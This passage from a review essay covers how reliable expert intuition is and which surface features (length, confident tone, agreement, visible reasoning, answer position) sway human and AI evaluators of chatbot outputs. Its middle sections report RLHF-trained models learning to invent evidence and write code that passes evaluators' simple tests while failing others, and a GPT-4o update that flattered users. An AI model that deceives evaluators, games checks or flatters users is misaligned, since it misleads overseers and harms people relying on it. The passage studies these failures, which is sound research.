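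In 2013 Tobia and colleagues reported that philosophers failed this test too. In the Switch case, 89 percent of philosophers approved of flipping the switch when they imagined doing it themselves, compared with 64 percent when they imagined someone else doing it. Non-philosophers were more likely to approve when they imagined someone else doing it. But Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for the same effect in a large study and concluded that it probably does not exist in either group.

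Regina Rini raises a different difficulty in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. She asks why philosophers were thinking about the trolley problem afresh, when most had formed an opinion years earlier and could have repeated it. If they had repeated it, the order of the cases should have made no difference. But the order did make a difference, which suggests that something else was going on.

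She considers that some participants may not have been philosophers, may not have been paying attention, or may never have settled on an opinion and gave one only because the survey required it. In a separate survey of professional philosophers, just under half gave a plain verdict on whether to flip the switch. The rest leaned one way or chose another answer, such as that there is no fact of the matter. If any of these possibilities explained the results, the results would not show that philosophers' settled opinions are unreliable.

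The remaining possibility is that some philosophers have opinions that change from one occasion to the next. Rini thinks this threatens the expertise defence only if those philosophers believe their opinions are stable, because someone who knows they are torn about Switch will not build a theory on it. She also cites a 2010 study by Jennifer Cole Wright, in which order affected ordinary people's judgements less when they felt confident in them, so people may have some sense of which of their judgements are stable.

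Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed parts of the 2015 study in response to an early version of this argument. They included questions about familiarity and stability to identify philosophers who should have had an opinion to repeat, but order affected these philosophers as much as the rest. Rini has replied that few professionals like to describe their opinions as unstable, so simply asking them may not separate those who rely on an intuition from those who are privately unsure. This doubt is reasonable, but it does not restore much confidence in experts, because a developer or employer who wants to know whether an expert's judgement is stable would also have to ask, and would get the same answers.

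Horne and Livengood objected that someone may learn from an earlier case, so a different verdict on a later one need not be an error. Schwitzgebel replies that specialists could hardly have learned anything from two cases they already knew. He also notes that everyone answered the question about double effect after seeing all the cases, so the effect of order on their answers meets Horne and Livengood's definition of a genuine order effect. But that effect did not recur in 2015. The stronger evidence comes from ratings made as participants went through the cases, so it depends on the assumption that experts had nothing left to learn, which seems safe for ethics professors reading about a runaway boxcar.

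Horne and Livengood also doubt that reading two cases in a survey has a lasting effect on anyone's philosophy. Schwitzgebel agrees, but he worries that opinions are unstable and shift from day to day. Michael Otsuka has suggested how order might have a lasting effect on a whole field. In one trolley case, the side track loops back to the main line, so the boxcar would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Philosophers first met this case alongside Switch, and many accept diverting the boxcar. Otsuka wonders whether they would have rejected doing so if they had first met a version closer to Push. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order in which authors present trolley cases and the views they defend.

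### Where experts may do better

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five biases, mostly effects of wording, on moral philosophers and lay people. In one case, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and a man on a pier can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noises, with the result worded as either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Lay people's ratings depended on this wording, but philosophers' ratings did not change reliably.

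Philosophers were still clearly affected in a version of Tversky and Kahneman's dilemma. Across all five biases, the effects were somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann describe the shark case as a genuine advantage for philosophers. That is generous, since an effect can be significant in one group but not in another without the groups really differing. They also did not correct for testing several effects at once, and concede that the shark result would not survive such a correction.

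Their more cautious conclusion is easier to accept: experts may resist some biases and not others, and finding out which requires experiments. Their study did not test order effects, so it gives no reason to expect experts to resist them.

### The reflection defence

In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues found that ordinary people who were prompted to think carefully about well-known philosophical cases gave much the same verdicts as people who weren't. The study tested the reflection defence, another objection to surveys, which holds that philosophy relies on intuitions that survive careful thought, whereas people filling in a questionnaire report whatever occurs to them.

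That result could mean that people's first verdicts were already the ones they would defend, as with most answers in the two-response experiments. It could also mean that untrained people do not know what to think about when told to think harder. The 2015 study of philosophers gives reason to doubt that training would solve this, since its participants knew how to analyse a case and still showed the order effect.

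Many of the philosophers in that study had already spent months thinking about such problems. If long reflection produces stable opinions, those who specialised in ethics should have had them before the experiment began. This weakens the objection that a minute and a half is not serious reflection and that philosophers spend months on a problem before they publish.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman are surprised by their result. They have found no level of expertise at which order stops affecting people's ratings, but they still expect that a few people, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the central papers on the trolley problem, would rate the cases the same way whatever the order.

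### How many verdicts change?

An effect can be statistically significant without changing most people's verdicts. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that the evidence does not show moral intuitions to be unreliable enough to cause trouble for moral philosophy. On this view, their reliability depends on how often a change of frame would reverse a verdict.

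In the 2012 study, the share of philosophers who rated Switch and Push alike rose from 54 to 73 percent when Push came first. If order influenced people in only one direction, a rough estimate is that 19 percent of the philosophers would have changed their answer and 81 percent would have given the same one either way. An effect of that size doesn't make expert judgement worthless, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that most philosophers may have been unaffected.

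The true share could be higher, because people who move in opposite directions cancel each other out. If 30 percent of philosophers shifted towards rating the cases alike and 11 percent shifted away, the gap would still be 19 points, but 41 percent would have changed their answer. Researchers cannot tell these possibilities apart by comparing one group with another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism of earlier work on moral framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They studied four kinds of framing effect by testing the same people under both frames.

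Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly someone holds an intuition even when the verdict stays the same. This matters when people combine judgements. A philosopher may have to weigh one intuition against another, and a developer may average ratings on a seven-point scale, where a drop from 6 to 5 lowers the average even though both ratings are favourable.

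Schwitzgebel points out that a 20 percent chance of instability is worrying when one judgement supports the next. If an argument depends on three such judgements, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being stable, the chance that all three are stable is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. An evaluator who judges a long AI output by approving each step faces the same problem.

### When can people trust an expert's intuition?

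The philosophers' results seem hard to reconcile with the good quick judgements of fire captains and chess masters. In 2009 Kahneman and Gary Klein, the psychologist known for studying fire captains, addressed this apparent conflict in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Although Klein had spent his career admiring expert intuition and Kahneman documenting its failures, they agreed on two conditions for trusting it.

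The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert notices reliably predict what happens next. The expert also needs enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those connections. Neither condition is enough alone. A roulette player learns the result of every bet within seconds, but there is no pattern to learn. A radiologist works with images that contain real signs of disease, but may seldom find out which diagnoses were wrong. An anaesthetist can learn more easily, because a patient's breathing and blood pressure soon show the effect of a decision.

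Moral philosophers get little feedback on whether their judgements are right. Nothing happens after a seminar to show that pushing the man off the footbridge was wrong. Colleagues may agree or disagree, but they learned from the same books and may have met the cases in the same order. Weinberg and colleagues argued in 2010, from research on expertise in other fields, that philosophical training probably doesn't provide the kind of feedback that teaches people to avoid distortions. The later experiments fit that prediction.

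It is harder to say whether moral philosophy offers a regular environment, because philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths for intuitions to track. But trolley cases are a poor place to look for regularity, since philosophers invent them to separate features that usually go together, such as killing someone and intending to harm them. In 1951 John Rawls proposed basing moral theories on judgements about fairly easy cases likely to arise in ordinary life. At the time he excluded hypothetical cases altogether, and by that standard a philosopher's verdict on Switch should never have carried much weight. The trolley experiments may therefore underestimate how stable the same philosophers' judgements are about everyday lies and broken promises.

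A lack of feedback may also explain why general training in reasoning helps less than one might hope. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which undergraduates did no better on the four-card task after a 40-hour course in formal logic, and another where intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students. They suggest that training with feedback may work better than encouraging people to deliberate, and point to research on forecasting tournaments, in which participants predict political events and later find out whether they were right.

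Kahneman and Klein warn against using an expert's confidence as a guide to accuracy. Wright's finding that confident judgements are more stable is consistent with this warning, because the two-response experiments showed that a stable judgement can be wrong. A developer who keeps only confident experts may get more consistent ratings, but cannot assume that those ratings are more accurate.

Whether the two conditions hold depends more on the task than on the job title. A pharmacist who has corrected thousands of prescriptions has good reason to trust a sudden doubt about 12 tablets a day, but may have had no useful feedback on whether written advice reassures an anxious patient. A developer could supply some of the missing feedback by telling evaluators, soon after each rating, whether the dose was wrong, but it has no equivalent correction for someone judging whether a condolence message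 sounds sincere.

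## Which surface features sway people who evaluate AI outputs?

Kahneman and Klein trust intuition only where its cues are reliable. Before checking any facts, someone rating an AI output can notice its length and layout, how sure it sounds, whether it agrees with the user and whether it shows its reasoning. Any of these cues can prompt a pleasant feeling that becomes the verdict if nothing contradicts it. A cue misleads evaluators if it raises their ratings of answers that are no better. The most informative experiments therefore change one feature while holding accuracy constant, which many studies of AI outputs fail to do.

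### Length and formatting

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted mistakes in answers to 40 general questions. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer and edited them by hand where necessary. Half of the versions were about 100 words long and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained false claims, and some had correct facts in poor English. One bad answer about stress recommended 10 cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

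Then 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, with a compulsory wait of 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of *d* points gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a tie counts as half a win.

| Answer | Crowdworkers, 100 words | Crowdworkers, 50 words | GPT-4, 100 words | GPT-4, 50 words |
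|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1482 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1206 | 851 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 861 | 710 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar | 1015 | 921 | 771 | 582 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating among crowdworkers by 121 Elo points, while introducing several major errors lowered it by only 66. Against the full correct answer, the short one therefore has an expected score of 33 percent and the one with major errors 41 percent. GPT-4 and a small group of experts both penalised major errors more than brevity, but GPT-4 still preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one.

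The long and short correct answers were equally accurate, but an extra 50 words may contain useful information, and the instructions told GPT-4 to consider the level of detail. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a test in which length mattered less. Two AI evaluators chose between passages of normal length and passages of more than 300 words, all of which contained the correct answer to a question. They picked the longer passage between 40 and 55.5 percent of the time, showing no significant preference. Length may matter less when an evaluator is looking for one particular fact.

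Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that human raters gave longer answers higher ratings only until the answers became repetitive.

AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 instructions, had the same weakness. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), its designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers analysed. The problem became clear once AlpacaEval was in use as a public leaderboard.

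Chatbot Arena began to correct for style in 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B + *gz*)).

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *g* is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A gap of 20 words therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then puts length, lists, headers and bold type on a common scale.

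In LMSYS's calculation, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in length gives an answer a 56 percent chance of winning, and a one-unit lead in lists gives it 51 percent. When LMSYS left out length, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

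These effects on a single vote are modest, but they changed the ranking. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Other leaderboards have since adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a correction for length, formatting and loading time, the last of which is not a feature of the answer.

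### Confident and cheerful tone

To study confidence, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error, excluding outputs in which the model refused to answer.

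| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60 pence per pair of outputs, and many may not have bothered. A confident tone may also have made checking seem unnecessary.

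The experiment did not hold accuracy constant across styles. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Their low error rate is also uncertain, because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style and knew what they expected to find. The evidence that crowdworkers missed errors in the authoritative answers is stronger, since they reported only about one error for every eleven expected from the researchers' error rate.

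More assertive outputs also received higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not show which caused the other, because people may perceive better answers as more assertive.

In 2025, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) extended its adjustment to cover emojis and emotional tone. It used a Gemini model to classify the tone of replies from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Arena suspects that this reflects requests such as "roast me", where the user has asked for an insult. A vote for a striking tone can therefore be a sensible judgement of whether the model followed instructions.

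Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena complained that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025, a software developer's blog). Developers have a reason to work on whatever voters like once a ranking brings publicity.

### How training can make errors more convincing

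Training on ratings can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers trained the question-answering model once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and once on people's judgements of similar answers.

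| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. Each question had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

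To hold accuracy constant, Wen and colleagues also examined only the cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. When the reward was based on judgements of similar answers, evaluators approved 41.0 percent of these wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent afterwards. The trained models had begun to invent evidence, select supporting quotations and build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

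In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each program, nearly always simple ones. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests while failing others. The evaluators had reflected beyond a first impression, but the model's training had favoured errors that their usual checks would miss. People who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test may therefore catch fewer errors than expected if they check outputs in predictable ways.

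The design of the programming experiment partly explains its result, because the reward imitated a known weakness. The reward from Chatbot Arena was not designed that way, but it also made wrong answers more convincing. The models were small by 2024 standards and the evaluators had to work quickly, so the size of the effect may be different for current models or for people with unlimited time.

### Agreement with the user

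Evaluators may also prefer an answer because it takes their side. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. One commercial example is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI began to withdraw in April 2025, three days after finishing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

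OpenAI believes that the new reward based on users' clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process did not test for it. OpenAI followed the users' preferences and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

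The testers' unease came from informal sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", so a hunch was a better guide here than users' measured preferences. This is some evidence against the argument that evaluators should be people who reflect, but one case proves little, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Its account also gives no figures for how much users preferred the sycophantic version. In a passage of its first statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

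*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person asking for advice about a dispute on a Reddit forum, where other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

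Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, or 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and were more willing to use the same source of advice again. Yet the endorsing replies left them more convinced that they were right, by 25 percent in the live conversations, and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an endorsing one. Some participants described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair. People who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected, so seeking impartial advice does not necessarily protect an evaluator from flattery.

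The experiments did not hold accuracy constant, because changing whether a reply agreed with the user also changed its verdict on who was right. In the imagined disputes, the endorsing reply contradicted the consensus on Reddit, which is a reasonable standard but not a fact like the daily limit for paracetamol. The live conversations had no such standard. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people penalizing criticism rather than rewarding agreement.

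Cheng and colleagues found much the same effects after controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. But all the participants were judging advice they had received or imagined receiving. A paid evaluator reading a stranger's conversation has less to gain from hearing that the stranger was right, so the evaluator could be a better judge of advice about personal disputes than the user who clicks thumbs-up.

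### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now display some of their reasoning, or a summary of it, before they answer. Evaluators might take the displayed reasoning as a sign of quality even if it doesn't make the answer better. The closest evidence comes from research on how people judge other people.

In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) ran 13 studies in which participants read short descriptions of imaginary reasoners. Some reasoners followed their intuition and spent little time on a problem, while others thought long and hard. Some descriptions also said that the accuracy of the reasoner's past answers was very high or very low, while others didn't mention accuracy. Participants rated how good each person was at reasoning. In most of the studies, they also rated how smart the person was and whether they would follow the person's advice.

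Participants preferred the slow thinker at every level of accuracy. In the first study, which had 239 participants, the difference in average ratings ranged from 0.53 to 1.58 standard deviations and was largest when the description omitted accuracy. The preference held when both thinkers scored 95 percent, when the wording made intuition sound efficient, and when the participants were French or Indian.

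In the second study, participants bet on one reasoner and could win £1 if that person solved a problem. About 77 percent bet on the accurate slow thinker and 22 percent on the accurate fast one. Both descriptions said only that accuracy was "very high", so participants may have assumed that the slow thinker was a little more accurate. The study with identical scores of 95 percent is therefore better evidence that people value slow thinking for its own sake. People might still reasonably expect a careful thinker to cope better with an unfamiliar problem, but this hardly explains why the slower person seemed smarter with the same score.

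ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 showed the same preference when the researchers gave each model the descriptions 240 times. Their average ratings differed from people's by about half a point on the 11-point scale. Both models are now old, and the study does not show how current AI evaluators behave.

De Neys and Raoelison also tested whether the preference depends on reflection. In the strictest version, which used the two-response method, participants had 5.5 seconds to give their first rating while remembering a pattern of crosses. When the description left out accuracy, they rated the slow thinker 1.89 points higher at first and 2.80 points higher after reflecting, so the preference was present from the start and reflection strengthened it. This intuition may be part of the appeal of the argument that evaluators should be people who reflect.

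Intuitive thinkers also seem to prefer deliberative thinkers, according to Raoelison and De Neys (2026), in *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, a follow-up with 241 people. The preference depends on the task. De Neys and Raoelison expect it to disappear for trivial sums, where slowness suggests difficulty. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, found that people favour intuition when authenticity matters. A chatbot that displayed three paragraphs of planning before a condolence message might therefore seem less sincere.

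None of these studies showed participants an AI model's reasoning. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that how showing it affects trust is a question for future work. There is more direct evidence about explanations given with an answer. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chenglei Si and others in which people relied too much on explanations that were convincing but wrong. The arguments that misled Wen's evaluators were also convincing but wrong explanations. Careful evaluators can check the reasoning a model displays, but hurried ones may take its presence as a reason not to check.

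### When are style and warmth real merits?

Style can reasonably influence an evaluation. A frightened patient is more likely to follow clear instructions than muddled ones, and a grieving person has good reason to prefer a kind reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, calls usefulness and support desirable qualities that can have unintended side effects.

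Surface features can also indicate how accurate an output is. Hosking and colleagues checked some outputs themselves and found factual errors in 25 percent of those written in simple language and 18.6 percent of those written in complex language. The sample was small, but if the difference is real, an evaluator would have been right to trust the complex outputs slightly more.

A statistical adjustment cannot separate the appeal of a surface feature, such as length, from the value of the content that comes with it. Suppose longer medical answers win votes because they mention the maximum dose. A formula that removes the advantage of length will also remove some of the credit for mentioning the dose. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step explanations can make an answer both longer and better. It said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

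One suitable trial would vary style and correctness independently. Researchers could write four answers to the paracetamol question, combining the right or wrong limit with a plain or polished style, and show each evaluator one at random. The results might look like this, with invented average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Daily limit in the answer | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
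| 8 tablets (right) | 5 | 6 |
| 12 tablets (wrong) | 2 | 5 |

Polish adds 1 point to the correct answer's score, which may be a fair reward for clarity, but it adds 3 points to the dangerous answer's score. The gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1, and this 2-point loss measures how much polish distracts evaluators. The researchers would need to leave room at the top of the scale, because a correct answer that already scores nearly 7 cannot gain much from polish.

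If polish added 1 point to both answers, whether they deserved it would depend on what raters were asked to judge. The extra point could be fair in a rating of overall quality but not in a rating of accuracy alone, because the polished and plain versions of each answer recommend the same dose.

However, people find it hard to rate separate qualities independently, as the affect heuristic would suggest. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers written for a different request. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these answers, although being irrelevant did not make them less accurate. When Wu and Aji asked for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became better at penalising factual errors, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly.

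In one experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from agreement by writing both the endorsing and the disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. Endorsement raised the ratings of quality. Warmth had no significant effect on those ratings, on how right participants felt, or on how willing they were to make amends. A developer can therefore mark a reply down for endorsing a bad decision without marking it down for its warmth.

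## Does it matter which AI output is read first?

In a pairwise comparison, one output has to come first. If an evaluator comparing two answers to the paracetamol question tends to prefer the one on the left, a model whose answers usually appear there will look better than it is. AI researchers usually call this order effect position bias. Psychological research on primacy and recency gives no firm prediction about which side should benefit, so this has to be tested directly.

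### Tests on people

There is little direct evidence on how reading order affects people's judgements. The most informative test is *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted the same advertisement at different points in a chatbot's answer. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall. The researchers randomised which version appeared on the left.

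The study collected more than 18,000 judgements. Leaving out ties, people chose the left version 50.8 percent of the time when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 50.9 percent when it did not. Both figures are too close to 50 to show an order effect. But people had to read carefully enough to identify which version placed the advertisement earlier and submit its text, and the researchers replaced the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The result may not apply to public leaderboards, where visitors can vote for the first answer without finishing the second.

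In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing by language models, evaluators chose option B in 43.6 percent of votes and option A in 39.2 percent. Of the votes for either A or B, 52.7 percent went to B. The evaluators had to justify every choice, so writing reasons did not remove the imbalance. However, B may have been the better output slightly more often.

Other researchers have guarded against an order effect without measuring it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two code suggestions, one above the other, in random order. Programmers pressed one key to accept the top suggestion and two keys to accept the bottom one. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused these votes but kept only those for the bottom suggestion, because some users may have accepted the top one with little comparison. That suspicion is reasonable, though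 the extra key could also have favoured the top suggestion among people who had read both.

People can be sensitive to position in other settings. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when people and AI agents chose from randomly ordered lists, position influenced the people more than the agents. A long list gives people more reason to stop reading early than a pair does, so this result may not apply to pairwise comparisons.

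### Tests on AI evaluators

Researchers know much more about AI evaluators, because they can give a model the same pair twice with the positions reversed. A consistent evaluator chooses the same output both times. Ai and colleagues ran this test on eight models. The table shows the models' overall preferences when the advertisement had a label.

| Model | Chose the left version (excluding ties) | Changed its verdict after the swap |
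|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 47% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 32% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 39% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36% | 40% |

GPT-5.4 changed 13 percent of its verdicts but still chose the left version about half the time, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. An even split between left and right is therefore weak evidence that a model is consistent. The share of changed verdicts also depended on the question, at 13 percent when GPT-5.4 was asked which version read more naturally and 52 percent when it was asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click.

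Some of these changes could be random, since a model may answer the same request differently on two occasions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) separates random changes from the effect of order for Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities without writing out any reasoning. Repeating an identical request changed Jev's choice 1.4 percent of the time, while reversing the order changed it about 9 percent of the time. Jev leaned towards the second option in one set of political science questions and had almost no average lean in another.

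A model may also respond to the label "A" or "B" rather than to the position. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, varied labels and positions independently. Position made almost no difference for the model Clef Flash, but changing a joke's label from A to B lowered its chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, and the same change raised a summary's chance by 8.2 points. Studies that always label the first output "A" cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

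Models also differ in which position they favour. Among the eight that Ai and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the left version, while Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek leaned clearly towards the right. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini preferred it on 17, which could easily be chance.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which the evaluator chose the first text anywhere from 11 to 92 percent of the time. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent and 49 percent of the time. Developers therefore can't rely on a published correction for reading order and have to test their own evaluator on their own task.

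Order matters most when two outputs are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that order could have almost no effect on GPT-4's judgements when one model was much better than the other. A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the same pattern. Order is therefore less of a concern for a developer who wants to reject a poor model than for one choosing between two versions of a good one.

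### A direct comparison of models and people

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) found that the order of questions affected estimates by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those by people who had completed the same tasks for a study published in 2019. It did not vary the order of outputs. In one task, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Participants estimated the chance that each was the pilot, learned that one of them had spoken to air traffic control, and estimated again. Either before or after these questions, they also estimated how many pilots and flight attendants speak to air traffic control.

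In a similar task about a doctor and a nurse, however, order affected people as well as both models. On a scale where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.5 a large one, the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people. The study therefore supports the claim that these two models were more sensitive to order than people were.

The order effect was also not obviously a mistake. When Claude first estimated how many nurses perform surgery, it always said afterwards that the person who had performed surgery was certainly the doctor. When it made the estimate last, it typically put the probability that the person was the doctor at 95 percent. Claude nearly always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, and if that is true, certainty is correct. Making the estimate first seems to have helped Claude apply its own stated belief.

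### Separating order from quality

Suppose output A wins 62 percent of comparisons with output B when evaluators see A first, and 50 percent when they see it second. A developer who always showed A first would report 62 percent. With counterbalancing, where A is shown first in half of the comparisons, A would win 56 percent, the average of the two.

A logistic model, like the Bradley–Terry model used for reward models and leaderboards, gives almost the same result. Let *q* be A's lead in quality and *c* the advantage of coming first:

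P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q* + *cx*)),

where *x* is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. Taking the logarithm of the odds in each case gives

*q* + *c* = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.490 and *q* − *c* = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.

Both *q* and *c* are therefore about 0.245. The advantage of coming first equals A's lead in quality, so A and B are equally likely to win when A comes second. If *c* were zero, A would have a 56.1 percent chance of winning.

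The two methods give different results when the order effect is stronger. If A won 95 percent of comparisons when first and 50 percent when second, the average would be 72.5 percent, but the logistic model would give 81.3 percent. The average estimates how often A would win if a coin toss decided the order, while the model estimates how often A would win if order had no influence. The model assumes that coming first adds the same amount to the log odds in every comparison. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that averaged results generally don't fit a single set of quality scores, so they estimate a separate order term for each AI evaluator.

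Cai and colleagues also show that developers can estimate this term even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose evaluators see A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three differences in quality add up to zero because the comparisons form a circle, but each comparison also includes one advantage for coming first, so the three log odds add up to 3*c*. This assumes the advantage is constant, which is doubtful for a model such as GPT-5.4, whose sensitivity to order varied so much between questions.

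### What each remedy leaves in place

Randomising the order requires the least work of the remedies, because each pair needs only one judgement. It stops the order from systematically favouring one model, but any single choice may still depend on position. A reward model learns from those single choices, so some of its training data will still be wrong. Random order also makes a better output's advantage look smaller, as in the 95 percent example.

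A fixed order can also make an AI evaluator seem better or worse to its developer than it is, depending on where the preferred response appears. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI evaluators agreed with people on 63.0 percent of pairs when the response people preferred came first, and on 69.3 percent when it came second.

Judging every pair in both orders shows which choices depend on position, but it doubles the number of judgements. Human evaluators who see the same pair twice may remember their first answer, so each order usually goes to different people. The developer then has to decide what to do when the two judgements disagree.

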